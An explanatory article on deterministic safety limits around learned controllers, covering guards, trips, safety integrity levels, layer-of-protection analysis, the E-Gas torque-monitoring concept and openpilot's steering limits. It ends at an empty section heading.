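# Deterministic safety limits around learned controllers in power systems, vehicles and robots

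## Learned controllers, limits and safe states

A deterministic safety limit is a bound, either fixed in advance or computed by explicit rules, that engineers place between a machine and the software that controls it. Lifts, boilers and power stations had such limits long before they had computers. A growing share of control software now consists of *learned controllers*, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. One example is a neural network that turns camera images into a steering torque. A learned controller is usually right, but its designers can only estimate statistically how often it is wrong. They therefore let it control the machine within simpler safeguards, such as a cap on torque, a speed limit, a voltage at which a breaker opens, or a simple second controller that can take over.

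The *safety envelope* is the set of commands or states that the designers permit. The *guard* is the part that enforces the envelope by clipping, replacing or blocking commands. Depending on their field, engineers also call it a monitor, checker, safety filter or shield. *Runtime assurance* means checking an untrusted controller while it runs and overriding it when needed, instead of proving it safe beforehand.

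### From a neural network to a motor

Machines of this kind are cyber-physical systems, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems* as systems whose behaviour depends on both their computational and their physical parts. They basically operate in a loop in which sensors measure the world, a controller computes a command, an actuator (a motor, a valve, a brake) carries it out, the physical process responds, and the sensors measure the result. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses automated emergency braking as an example. The car models the positions and movements of nearby cars and cyclists, largely with machine learning, then assesses the situation and brakes, overriding the driver if necessary. If a cyclist is missing from the model, the system won't brake for them, even if the brakes work well.

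A learned controller works in a feedback loop, so its mistakes affect its later inputs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot control, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which puts the robot in a situation that its training examples never covered. The controller then bases its next command on that situation.

It helps to follow one command all the way down. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, ran learned policies on a Franka arm, a common research robot. Fifty times a second the neural network outputs a target angle for each joint. It does not output torque, and few such networks do. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* (2026) gives the reason: an arm needs feedback 500 to 1,000 times a second, while learned models manage 10 to 50 outputs in that time. A conventional loop running at 1,000 cycles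 a second therefore turns each target into torque, by a rule of roughly this form:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed + gravity compensation

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a shock absorber. About twenty of these cycles run between network outputs. In the Franka set-up, software then clamps the torque to the joint's limits and caps its rate of change at 990 newton-metres per second, or about one newton-metre per cycle.

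*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes the next stage, the motor drive, which switches transistors to apply voltages to the motor windings, measures the resulting currents and the rotor's position, and adjusts the voltages until the motor produces the desired torque. The arm then moves, its sensors report the new angles, and the network computes its next target.

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that the policy neither observes how its target becomes torque nor represents that conversion in its output. Suppose the target joint angles would put the hand a few centimetres below the surface of a table. The table stops the hand before the joints reach those angles, and the servo pushes harder as the gap between target and actual angle grows, until something yields or a limit trips. The policy's output does not distinguish this from a normal reach.

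A guard can sit at several points along the chain. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a general arrangement in which the guard receives the measured state and the controller's proposed command, then outputs the command that the machine gets. Ideally, the guard changes the proposed command only when it would break a safety constraint. The guard does not depend on how the controller works internally, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without verifying the guard again.

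### What "probabilistic" and "deterministic" mean here

People often call the outputs of learned models probabilistic, and for some models this is literally true. Gao and colleagues explain that the robot model π0 starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into a sequence of movements, so the same camera image can lead to different movements on different runs. This is partly deliberate. A robot might be able to grasp a cup well by either the handle or the rim, but if the model averaged the two grasps, the gripper might miss both.

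Other models give the same output for the same input every time. ACT, another robot model in the same survey, has a random component during training, but its developers fix that component at its average value when they evaluate it. A repeatable output can still be wrong. Whether or not a model samples, its designers learn its error rate by testing it, and the rate depends on the test as well as the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, trained a controller that makes a humanoid robot copy human motions, and counted a failure when the height of the robot's trunk strayed more than 25 centimetres from the reference. In simulation, the controller succeeded on 87% of the motions in its training collection and on 51% of a set of leg-heavy motions from elsewhere. Nobody could have worked out either figure by inspecting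 the network, and neither predicts the success rate on a third set of motions.

Rueß and Burton list where the uncertainty comes from. The training data may not represent the conditions of use. The training procedure is a heuristic search, and can produce a network that gives wrong answers even on its training examples. How the network generalises between examples is hard to predict, and small changes in an input can produce large changes in the output.

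Testing also gives only a loose upper bound on an error rate. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues calculate that twenty clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 13.9%, and fifty with 5.8%. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. If each hour counts as a trial, demonstrating that rate by the same formula would take about three billion hours without a failure. This is much of the reason to use a guard simple enough for engineers to verify by other means.

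A deterministic guard always produces the same output for the same measurements and command. Its rule can be a single line. For example, if permitted commands run from −1 to 1, max(−1, min(1, u)) leaves any command u within that range unchanged and replaces any command outside it with the nearest limit. An engineer can read that line, test it at the boundaries and predict how it will handle future commands.

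A guard can behave predictably and still do the wrong thing, because its threshold may be wrong for the current load or its sensor may be faulty. A guard that predicts where the machine is heading also needs a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. Their example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, which rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when a crash is imminent. If the navigation unit failed, the same rule could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the designers added separate checks on the incoming data.

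A learned model is not a guard just because it behaves cautiously, though the two are often confused. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes robot models designed to stop work when people enter their operating area, but adds that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The robot relies on the same kind of learned perception to stop as it does for everything else.

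### Three kinds of limit

An *output cap* bounds the command itself. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes eight unattended robot stations, each with a gripper that closes with a bounded torque instead of to a fixed width. When a grasp goes wrong, the gripper stalls against the object and does no damage. An output cap is among the simplest guards because it needs no camera and no model of the surroundings, but it bounds only the quantity it acts on. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) describes work on HRP-5P, a humanoid with no torque sensors at its joints. The researchers compute torque from motor current, the motor's torque constant and the gear ratio, and they warn that friction can make the actual torque on the limb quite different. A cap on current therefore limits the force at the hand only approximately, and the approximation may not be accurate enough.

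A *state limit* bounds a condition of the machine or its surroundings, such as speed, distance or voltage. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. No command violates such a limit by itself, so the guard has to measure the distance and work out which commands would reduce it too far.

A *trip* is an automatic disconnection or shutdown when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, as when a household fuse blows. It does not correct the command. Bronars and colleagues had twelve people push a box around with a remotely operated Franka arm. The arm faulted if it violated its position, velocity or torque limits, and they counted any trial with a fault as failed.

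Even a tight output cap needs the other two limits alongside it, because a constant torque on a freely turning load produces a speed equal to torque × time ÷ moment of inertia. With a cap of only 1 newton-metre and a moment of inertia of 0.1 kilogram-square-metres, the load turns at 10 radians per second after one second. After ten seconds it turns at 100, close to a thousand revolutions a minute, although every command was within the cap. Friction will eventually stop the speed rising, but the cap does not determine at what speed. Similarly, a limit on the torque's rate of change does not limit the torque itself. A limit of 990 newton-metres per second allows a change of only about one newton-metre per cycle, but that adds up to 99 newton-metres in a tenth of a second, so the Franka set-up needs the torque clamp as well.

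A cap can make a machine less safe, because it also limits how hard the machine can brake. A car that can accelerate and brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared can go from rest to 10 metres per second in ten seconds, and then needs 50 metres to stop.

A system can also be within its state limits and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint "do not hit the wall", but it will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, before a controller that issues 50 commands a second issues another. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of more than 160 times gravity. Engineers reserve the term *safe set* for the states from which some available action can still keep the system out of danger. A guard that waits until the system reaches the limit will often act too late.

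### Safe states, backup controllers and the guard's two errors

After a guard rejects a command, the machine still has to do something. A *safe state* is a condition that the system can enter and remain in without harm. For a conveyor belt this is a standstill, and for most ground vehicles it is a standstill somewhere out of the way. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can fly repeatedly. For a spacecraft, they suggest a suitable orbit. Some machines do not always have an obvious safe state. Gao and colleagues observe that a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over, and that cutting the power may make a robot drop its load.

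A *backup controller* is the simple, trusted controller that takes over and brings the system to a safe state, or at least away from danger. On the F-16 it performs one manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at five times gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took control and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but the guard's operation did not depend on that. Rueß and Burton similarly require that emergency braking, started from any state inside the safety envelope, must leave the car inside it.

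Designers also have to decide when the backup returns control to the learned controller. Some guards return it as soon as the danger condition clears. Others wait until a separate release condition is met, which may require a person to inspect the problem.

A guard can miss a danger and let the machine leave the envelope, or it can produce a *false trip*, an intervention when there was no danger. With a given sensor and rule, moving the threshold generally reduces one error and increases the other. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does, and Hobbs and colleagues contrast two cases. Lift designers accept false trips freely because a door that reopens when nobody is in the way is a small nuisance compared with one that closes on a passenger. For Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving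 them unprotected. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, then prevent collisions. To find out what counted as interference, they had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

A guard can miss a danger or intervene needlessly, and these errors are harder to count than to define. A miss is easy to identify when the guard does not intervene and a crash follows. But when a guard intervenes and nothing bad follows, the record looks the same whether the intervention prevented an accident or interrupted normal work. Gao and colleagues therefore ask for independent evidence of whether danger was present before anyone labels an alarm false.

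### Three views of how much limits can carry

Engineers disagree about how far they can rely on deterministic limits. The most conservative keep safety in a separate system that contains no AI, built by conventional methods and rated by how rarely it may fail when needed (standards express this as a safety integrity level). Others, including Hobbs and colleagues, have the guard compute its limits as the system runs, from the current state and a model of what the machine can still do. Rueß and Burton argue that limits alone are not enough, because a safe channel with a switch suits only a rather small class of systems. In their view, a machine acting on its own in an open environment also needs evidence about its learned parts.

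They disagree on several questions, most of which experiments or operating experience can at least partly answer. How much safety does a simple guard add when the controller beneath it fails often? Are the limits right, and who would notice if they were not? Can the guard detect the dangers that matter with the sensors it has, and is stopping safe once it does? Does a learned controller that trains or runs under a guard stay well inside the limits, or does it repeatedly reach them?

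## The case for a separate safety system without AI

Engineers who look after refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations usually assume that every controller, whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network, will eventually be wrong. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) applies this assumption to AI. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, writes that AI safety researchers mostly try to make the AI trustworthy, while process safety engineers try to keep the plant safe even when the AI is untrustworthy.

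Koelemij has no objection to AI that optimises, advises or coordinates, and expects it to gain more authority over hazardous plants because the economic incentives are strong. But Koelemij argues that the AI should never be both optimiser and protector, so it should be unable to change a trip setting, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard. If an AI optimiser overheats a reactor, a separate temperature sensor, a small logic unit and a valve shut the reactor down in the same way whether the cause was a bad model, a software bug or an intruder who tampered with the optimiser's data.

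### Conservation of complexity

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) explain in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* why the separate system can be much more trustworthy than the rest of the plant's software. They define three kinds of complexity. Computational complexity is the computing resources an algorithm needs, but their argument depends on the other two. *Problem complexity* is the inherent complexity of a task in its simplest complete and accurate form. *Programming complexity* is the complexity of the software that carries it out. Poor design can raise programming complexity far above problem complexity, but no design can bring it below, a conjecture they call "conservation of complexity". For example, if a task involves forty quantities that all affect one another, the program has to handle those interactions somewhere, however well the code is organized.

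Engineers usually divide complicated software into fairly simple modules that communicate through defined interfaces. Wassyng and colleagues accept that this makes software easier to write and maintain, but argue that it doesn't reduce the complexity of the whole. Somebody still has to combine the modules, and the complexity moves into their interactions. They describe one business application in which more than 80,000 functions in a middle layer could call three functions in the database layer. An engineer who read only those three functions would learn little about what might happen to the database.

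Full separation avoids this because nobody has to put the two parts back together. One system runs the plant as productively as possible, and the other shuts it down when a measurement passes a limit. Together they are at least as complex as a single integrated system, and the control system may still be just as hard to verify. But the safety system has few functions, inputs and outputs, so the problem it solves is simple, and its software can be simple enough to check thoroughly.

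Wassyng and colleagues want the control software and the safety software to run on separate hardware. If the two shared a computer, engineers would have to show that neither could disturb the other through memory, processor time or communications. Separate hardware lets an inspector see every possible connection between them. It also makes changes easier, because an update to the control software can't alter the safety software.

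Separation doesn't protect against a mistake both systems share. Two isolated computers running the same faulty program will fail on the same input, so Wassyng and colleagues also ask for diversity, meaning the systems should differ in design as well as location.

### The Darlington shutdown systems

Wassyng and colleagues use the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario as their main example. Canadian regulations require nuclear plants to separate safety systems completely from control systems, and to isolate the safety systems from each other as far as possible. Darlington has two shutdown systems, with software of about 30,000 to 40,000 lines, while the plant's control software has more than 500,000. They argue that the difference in verification effort is much larger than the difference in length, because the number of situations to check grows exponentially with program size.

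The shutdown software is short because it has little to do. It reads quantities such as neutron levels, pressure, temperature and coolant flow, compares them with fixed limits, and starts a shutdown if one is out of range. Some routines calibrate signals or handle simple timing. Others use hysteresis, or separate thresholds for switching on and off, so that small changes in a reading near a limit don't repeatedly switch the output. A shutdown normally runs to completion once it has started, so the software needs almost no logic for reversing it. The control software has the harder job of keeping a constantly changing chain reaction stable at the highest permitted power, by making adjustments it may have to undo moments later.

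At this size, engineers can write the requirements mathematically, then verify the design against the requirements and the code against the design. Wassyng and colleagues consider this a very different task for systems under 100,000 lines of code than for systems of several hundred thousand. Without these methods, engineers would have to rely on testing alone.

Darlington provides evidence about program size but doesn't show how many accidents separation prevents. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that lines of code are a crude measure, that nobody has a good measure of problem complexity, and that conservation of complexity is a conjecture. But they don't need the conjecture to argue that a program that mostly compares readings with limits is easier to verify than a reactor control program more than ten times as long.

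They also concede that the analysis behind the limits is complicated, and that researchers are still working out how to show that the scientific software used for it is correct. By their own principle, some of the complexity has moved into calculations that engineers do before the plant runs. The advantage is that the engineers can take their time and have other people review the calculations.

Separation was already under pressure in 2012, from manufacturers rather than regulators, according to Wassyng and colleagues. Some wanted to connect safety-critical software to plant management and even billing systems. Others wanted redundant systems to communicate with each other so they could save on parts. Wassyng and colleagues know of no engineering argument against separation except efficiency, and reply that "safety always trumps efficiency". They also expect separation to save money over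 a plant's life, since a simple safety system should need fewer corrections, but they give no cost figures.

The proposal would extend the principle to other machines, including those that treat cancer with radiation. A doctor would enter the maximum dose for a patient into a small independent unit, which would measure the radiation and make sure the patient never received more. The unit would need no information about how the main software aims or shapes the beam.

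### How the standards measure protection

Two international standards set numerical targets for this approach. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process industries such as oil and chemicals. Both define *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a safety function that a plant needs no more than about once a year, the level depends on the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the function fails when needed. A SIL 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function fails between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. For functions used more often or continuously, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

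For simple hardware, engineers can estimate the probability from a short formula:

probability of failure on demand ≈ rate of hidden dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault that goes unnoticed until the next test has, on average, been present for half the interval. If a shut-off valve sticks once in 50 years and technicians test it every year, the result is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.01. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that when equipment can diagnose few of its own faults, its integrity depends critically on how often people test it.

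Software doesn't wear out. A bug is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, so the formula doesn't apply. IEC 61508 instead prescribes methods for developing and checking software, which become more demanding at higher integrity levels and give small programs a clear advantage. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) points out that these methods can't handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers can't analyse, and that people often regard trained networks as black boxes. Statistical testing could in theory fill the gap, but Ladkin notes that its use for safety software is controversial.

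The standards allow only modest safety claims for an ordinary control system, even one without AI. HSE's *Functional safety* says such systems are built more to maximise production than to prevent accidents, and that their failure often leads to accidents. HSE doesn't let a plant owner claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years. An owner who needs a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable has to treat the controller as a safety system.

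A control system can also act as a layer of protection, for example by closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, explains that under IEC 61511 this can reduce the calculated risk by at most a factor of ten. A better optimiser doesn't raise that limit. Kenexis also explains that an accident scenario may include no more than two such items. They must also meet conditions on independence.

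### A calculation with no credit for the AI

Engineers use these figures in *layer of protection analysis*. The method became prominent in Britain after the Buncefield accident of 2005, when petrol overflowed from a storage tank and the vapour exploded. The investigators' *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for independent, automatic overflow prevention. A group from industry and the regulators then suggested the analysis as a more consistent way to decide how reliable such protection must be, according to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*.

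The calculation multiplies how often something goes wrong by the probability that each independent layer fails and the probability that someone is present. Suppose an AI controller fills a fuel tank, and the owner has decided that a fatal explosion should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. Assume, pessimistically, that every overflow explodes and kills anyone nearby. The first figure below is the best that HSE allows for an ordinary control system, and the operator figure is HSE's typical value. The others are illustrative.

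| Step | Value | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI controller starts to overfill the tank | 0.088 per year | 0.088 |
| AI fails to correct its own mistake | 1 (no credit) | 0.088 |
| Operator fails to act on a separate alarm | 0.1 | 0.0088 |
| Someone is in the danger area | 0.25 | 0.0022 |
| Target | | 0.00001 |

The independent trip has to provide the remaining risk reduction. Its probability of failure on demand can be at most 0.00001 ÷ 0.0022, or about 0.0046, which is one failure in roughly 220 demands and requires SIL 2. If the sensor, logic unit and valve together develop a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years, testing them every five months gives a probability of 0.0042, which narrowly meets the limit for hardware failures.

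The AI caused the problem, and whatever made it misjudge the level once would probably make it misjudge the level again. An owner would therefore have weak grounds for arguing that the AI would usually notice the rising level and stop. If the AI were credited with a tenfold risk reduction for this, the trip would need only SIL 1.

The AI's quality still matters even when it gets no credit as a layer of protection. If it overfilled the tank ten times as often, the trip would have to be ten times as reliable, which means SIL 3. The starting figure of 0.088 dangerous failures a year, or one in 100,000 hours, also needs support. To show by testing alone, at 95% confidence, that a learned controller's rate is no higher than this, its owner would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. With a shorter record, a careful analyst would assume a higher rate and specify a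 more reliable trip.

The result depends heavily on the layers being independent. If the operator's alarm used the same gauge as the AI, a stuck gauge could give both a false reading. The analyst would have to remove the credit for the operator, and the trip would again need SIL 3. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of the post-Buncefield work on standards, lists mistakes that HSE found in early analyses of this kind. Some analysts were too optimistic about human error or counted the benefit of human checks twice. Others ignored faults that could disable several devices at once, or applied a risk target meant for all hazards to a single event. The tank example covers only one cause of overflow, but a real analysis adds up all of them, including stuck valves and human mistakes, before comparing the total with the target.

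### What regulators and standards bodies advise

In December 2025, security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

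The agencies' advice, which is voluntary, is less strict about control. They advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic during operation, they recommend points at which a person can intervene, prompted by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. Owners should also decide in advance how poor the AI's output may become before the plant reverts to non-AI automation. Manual operation is another fallback, but the agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills for it.

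CISA and its partners take a less strict position than Koelemij. They mention, without objection, small pre-trained models on local controllers that help keep equipment in a known safe state. They also expect that some software safety thresholds may move from fixed settings to anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Someone who favors strict separation could accept anomaly detection as an extra warning, but not as a replacement for the fixed trip.

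The main international document on AI and functional safety is a technical report known as TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, for example a network that decides when to stop a machine
- equipment that AI controls, with non-AI safety functions to keep it safe
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions

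Under the separation view, AI-controlled equipment should have protection that does not use AI. Engineers can use AI to help design the safety function if they check the result by conventional means, but the function itself cannot contain AI. Some existing standards also exclude AI from safety functions, according to an ISO/IEC report. The report also gives technical reasons for caution. Training on common cases can steer a model away from rare but real ones, and a model that keeps learning in service gradually departs from the behaviour engineers tested.

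TR 5469 contains guidance and no requirements. Ladkin also finds that its general description of AI doesn't fit adaptive control. The report describes an algorithm that uses a model to produce something like a prediction, whereas an adaptive controller sends commands to actuators and receives feedback on the results. NASA flew such a controller on a modified F-15 fighter to help pilots keep control after damage to the aircraft. Ladkin concludes that the report's considerations don't automatically apply to such controllers. This criticism matters less for a separate trip, which responds to the measured temperature or pressure regardless of how the controller works.

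The planned successor, TS 22440, will have three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the notice for the first part from the German standards institute DIN, lists requirements for the same three uses and states that engineers should apply them together with existing safety standards. The ISO/IEC project record shows that the committee draft of the third part was open for comment until April 2026. Reynolds & Moore, a safety consultancy with a voting member in the working group, warned in its June 2026 webinar notice, *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, that the series was still a draft and its content might change.

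Nuclear regulators have been cautious about AI without ruling it out. In April 2024, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reported in *Pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that nobody had yet used AI to deliver critical safety or security functions in the civil nuclear sector. It also worried that preconceived ideas about what a regulator will accept could make companies overly conservative. Later that year, the Canadian, British and American regulators published a joint paper. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper covers how to manage AI systems according to their autonomy and the consequences of their failure. But CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance.

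The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an exercise in which experts from across the nuclear field worked through a hypothetical case of AI monitoring a plant in real time. The results were released in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Monitoring a plant is a more limited role than deciding when to shut down its reactor.

### What the view concedes

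A separate safety system costs money and limits how much an optimiser can achieve. HSE asks for adequate margins between normal operation, the trip setting and the point where danger begins. Suppose a vessel becomes unsafe at 100 bar and its trip is set at 90. An AI that could safely run it at 95 can't do so, and will probably have to stay a few bar below 90 so that ordinary fluctuations don't cause false trips. Supporters of separation accept this loss because it means they don't have to trust the AI.

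A harder drawback to accept is that AI might prevent some accidents that simple devices can't. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, raises this possibility in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. Kindermann expects that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk after an accident. One day, an engineer might instead have to explain why they didn't use it. Kindermann reports that some colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for simpler applications.

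Complete separation isn't always possible either. Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that automatic braking has to work with a car's other functions, and that different systems may share processors and communication links. For systems that can't be fully separated, they suggest a small trusted core with a narrow interface to everything else, as in some operating systems. Engineers can still verify the core, but they also have to verify the interface.

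The view also depends on people being able to write the limits in advance. A trip responds only to the quantities and thresholds its designers chose, and they may have chosen wrongly. Koelemij describes how a manipulated optimiser could reduce a plant's safety margin through many small changes, each plausible by itself. A trip would do nothing until one of its measurements crossed a threshold.

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write suitable limits. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, describes a non-AI backup and a supervisor that enforces limits as two ways to make a learned component safer. When neither is available, the remaining option is redundancy, in which several learned models vote or combine their outputs. Different teams might build the models with different training data to make shared mistakes less likely,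 but the protection is then also AI.

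## Torque, speed and force limits in vehicles and robots

A car has one steering motor, and a robot arm usually has one motor per joint, so the controller and the guard have to act through the same hardware, whereas a refinery's safety system can have its own valve. Engineers therefore put several layers of limits around the shared motor and try to make the outer layers simple enough to trust.

### E-Gas: checking torque at three levels

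Once carmakers replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with electronics, a software fault could make a car speed up by itself. A working group of the German carmakers' association, the VDA, responded with a standard monitoring concept called E-Gas, after the German name for an electronic throttle. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) dates its use to the 1990s and calls its requirements the state of the art for other car systems too.

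Level 1 is the ordinary control software. It reads the pedal, calculates how much torque the driver wants and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition to deliver it.

Level 2 uses separate, simpler code to compute the most torque the pedal position could justify, and compares this with an estimate of what the engine is producing. The patent *Method for Simplifying Torque Monitoring, in Particular for Hybrid Drives* calls this comparison the core of torque monitoring and says its purpose is to avoid unintended acceleration. For example, level 2 might permit 20 newton-metres when the driver's foot is off the pedal. If the engine then produces 90 newton-metres for more than a fraction of a second, there is a fault, and level 2 cuts power to the throttle motor whatever the cause. A spring returns the throttle to a nearly closed position.

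Levels 1 and 2 normally share a processor, so level 3 checks it. A second chip sends the processor test questions, which it must answer correctly within a set time, using the same kinds of instructions that level 2 needs. After several wrong or late answers, the second chip switches off the power stages itself. This design provides less than the full separation that Wassyng and colleagues ask for.

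*Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) describes E-Gas and ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, as parts of an effort by manufacturers to reach the same level of safety. The E-Gas concept also applies to electric drives, with some changes. An electric motor has no throttle or air flow to measure, so level 2 estimates torque from the motor's currents and the rotor's position. It also has to check the direction of the torque, because a sign error could brake the wheels or push the car backwards.

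Fast detection also matters more, because an electric motor can deliver full torque almost instantly from standstill. In an 1,800-kilogram car with a 300 newton-metre motor, a 9:1 reduction gear and wheels of 0.33 metres radius, full torque produces an acceleration of about 4.5 metres per second squared. If level 2 takes 0.3 seconds to cut the drive, the car gains about 5 kilometres per hour, which could endanger people on a pedestrian crossing in front of it. An error of 30 newton-metres produces a tenth of that acceleration, which a driver could easily correct. Engineers can use calculations like these to choose how much deviation level 2 tolerates and for how long.

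In a hybrid vehicle, the engine and the electric motor both contribute to the total torque. *Monitoring system for a hybrid drive* (Niemann, 2011) describes a way to limit that total while keeping most of the existing engine software. The method subtracts the electric torque from the permitted total and gives the engine controller the remainder as its limit. If the permitted total is 200 newton-metres and the electric motor produces 60, the engine may produce 140. This is algebraically the same as checking that the sum of the two torques stays below the permitted total, but it depends on the electric drive reporting its torque correctly. If the drive reported 60 while producing 100, the total could reach 240 without an alarm, so the method assumes an electric drive that is already safe by itself.

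Texas Instruments, which sells microcontrollers for such designs, describes E-Gas as well trusted and suitable for other applications if their faults can be diagnosed and their time limits allow it. E-Gas uses the driver's pedal input to determine what the car should do. If a neural network supplies the torque request instead, level 2 can check whether the motor delivers the requested torque, but not whether the request was appropriate. A guard for the network therefore needs limits that are set independently of its request.

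### openpilot: a neural network behind a small microcontroller

openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, is a good example because anyone can read its limits. It steers within a lane and controls the distance to the car ahead. A neural network turns camera images into a planned path, and conventional code turns the path into steering and acceleration commands. These go to a small device called the panda, whose microcontroller passes them on to the car's internal network or blocks them.

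In *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma sets out three principles: the driver must always pay attention, must be able to retake control immediately, and must have time to react because the car can't change its path too quickly. The panda enforces the last two. Its variable `controls_allowed` becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. While it is false, the panda blocks openpilot's control messages. Early versions also disengaged when the driver pressed the accelerator. comma later made that optional, reasoning that Tesla's and General Motors' systems let the driver accelerate without disengaging. Its current requirement in *Safety* mentions only the brake pedal and the cancel button.

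comma says that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, or on anything else running on the main device. Users may therefore change the model or the tuning if they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. The second condition weakens the claim somewhat. The code that watches the driver through a camera runs on the main device, so the principle that the driver must pay attention depends on software outside the panda.

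#### Steering torque

The steering limits differ between car makes. In code from around 2024, openpilot sends these cars a new torque command 100 times a second. Each manufacturer defines its own units for the command, so the values are not in newton-metres and can't be compared across makes.

| | Toyota | Most Hyundai and Kia models |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum command | 1,500 | 384 |
| Largest increase per command | 15 | 3 |
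| Time from zero to maximum | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Largest decrease per command | 25 | 7 |
| Time from maximum to zero | 0.6 s | 0.55 s |

The main software clips its own commands to these values. The panda then checks them again and blocks any message outside its limits, so it should have to intervene only if the main software is faulty. The permitted decrease is larger than the increase because it's usually safer to withdraw torque quickly than to apply it quickly. However, according to a note in the Toyota code, the RAV4's steering faults if the decrease reaches 45 per command.

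On Hyundai and Kia cars, the permitted torque also falls when the driver steers the other way:

permitted torque = 384 + 2 × (50 − opposing driver torque), but never above 384 or below 0

The driver can apply up to 50 units of torque against openpilot before openpilot's own torque limit starts to fall. At 150 units, openpilot may apply only 184, and at 242 it may apply none, so the driver can always override it. The Toyota code instead keeps the command within 350 units of the torque that the steering motor reports. If the motor delivers much less torque than openpilot requested, this limit prevents the command from continuing to climb and then taking effect all at once.

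For Hyundai and Kia, comma's developers set the maximum by recording the strongest command that the car's original lane-keeping system sends, so the limits rely on the manufacturer's testing. Some models produce much more torque for the same command value, so their cap is 270, about 70% of the usual value. The limits also depend on the steering unit's own software, which restricts torque, usually according to speed.

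comma showed how much this inner layer matters with an experiment on a closed airstrip. Many cars accept high steering torque at low speed for automatic parking, and some hobbyists had exploited this by telling the steering unit that a fast-moving car was travelling at 5 miles per hour. When comma tried it in a Prius, the engineer thought the car would flip. comma concluded that no external guard could make the method safe. The steering motor could turn the wheels before a driver reacted, and an outside microcontroller would have to rely on an angle sensor that nobody designed for that purpose.

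#### Time and strength to override

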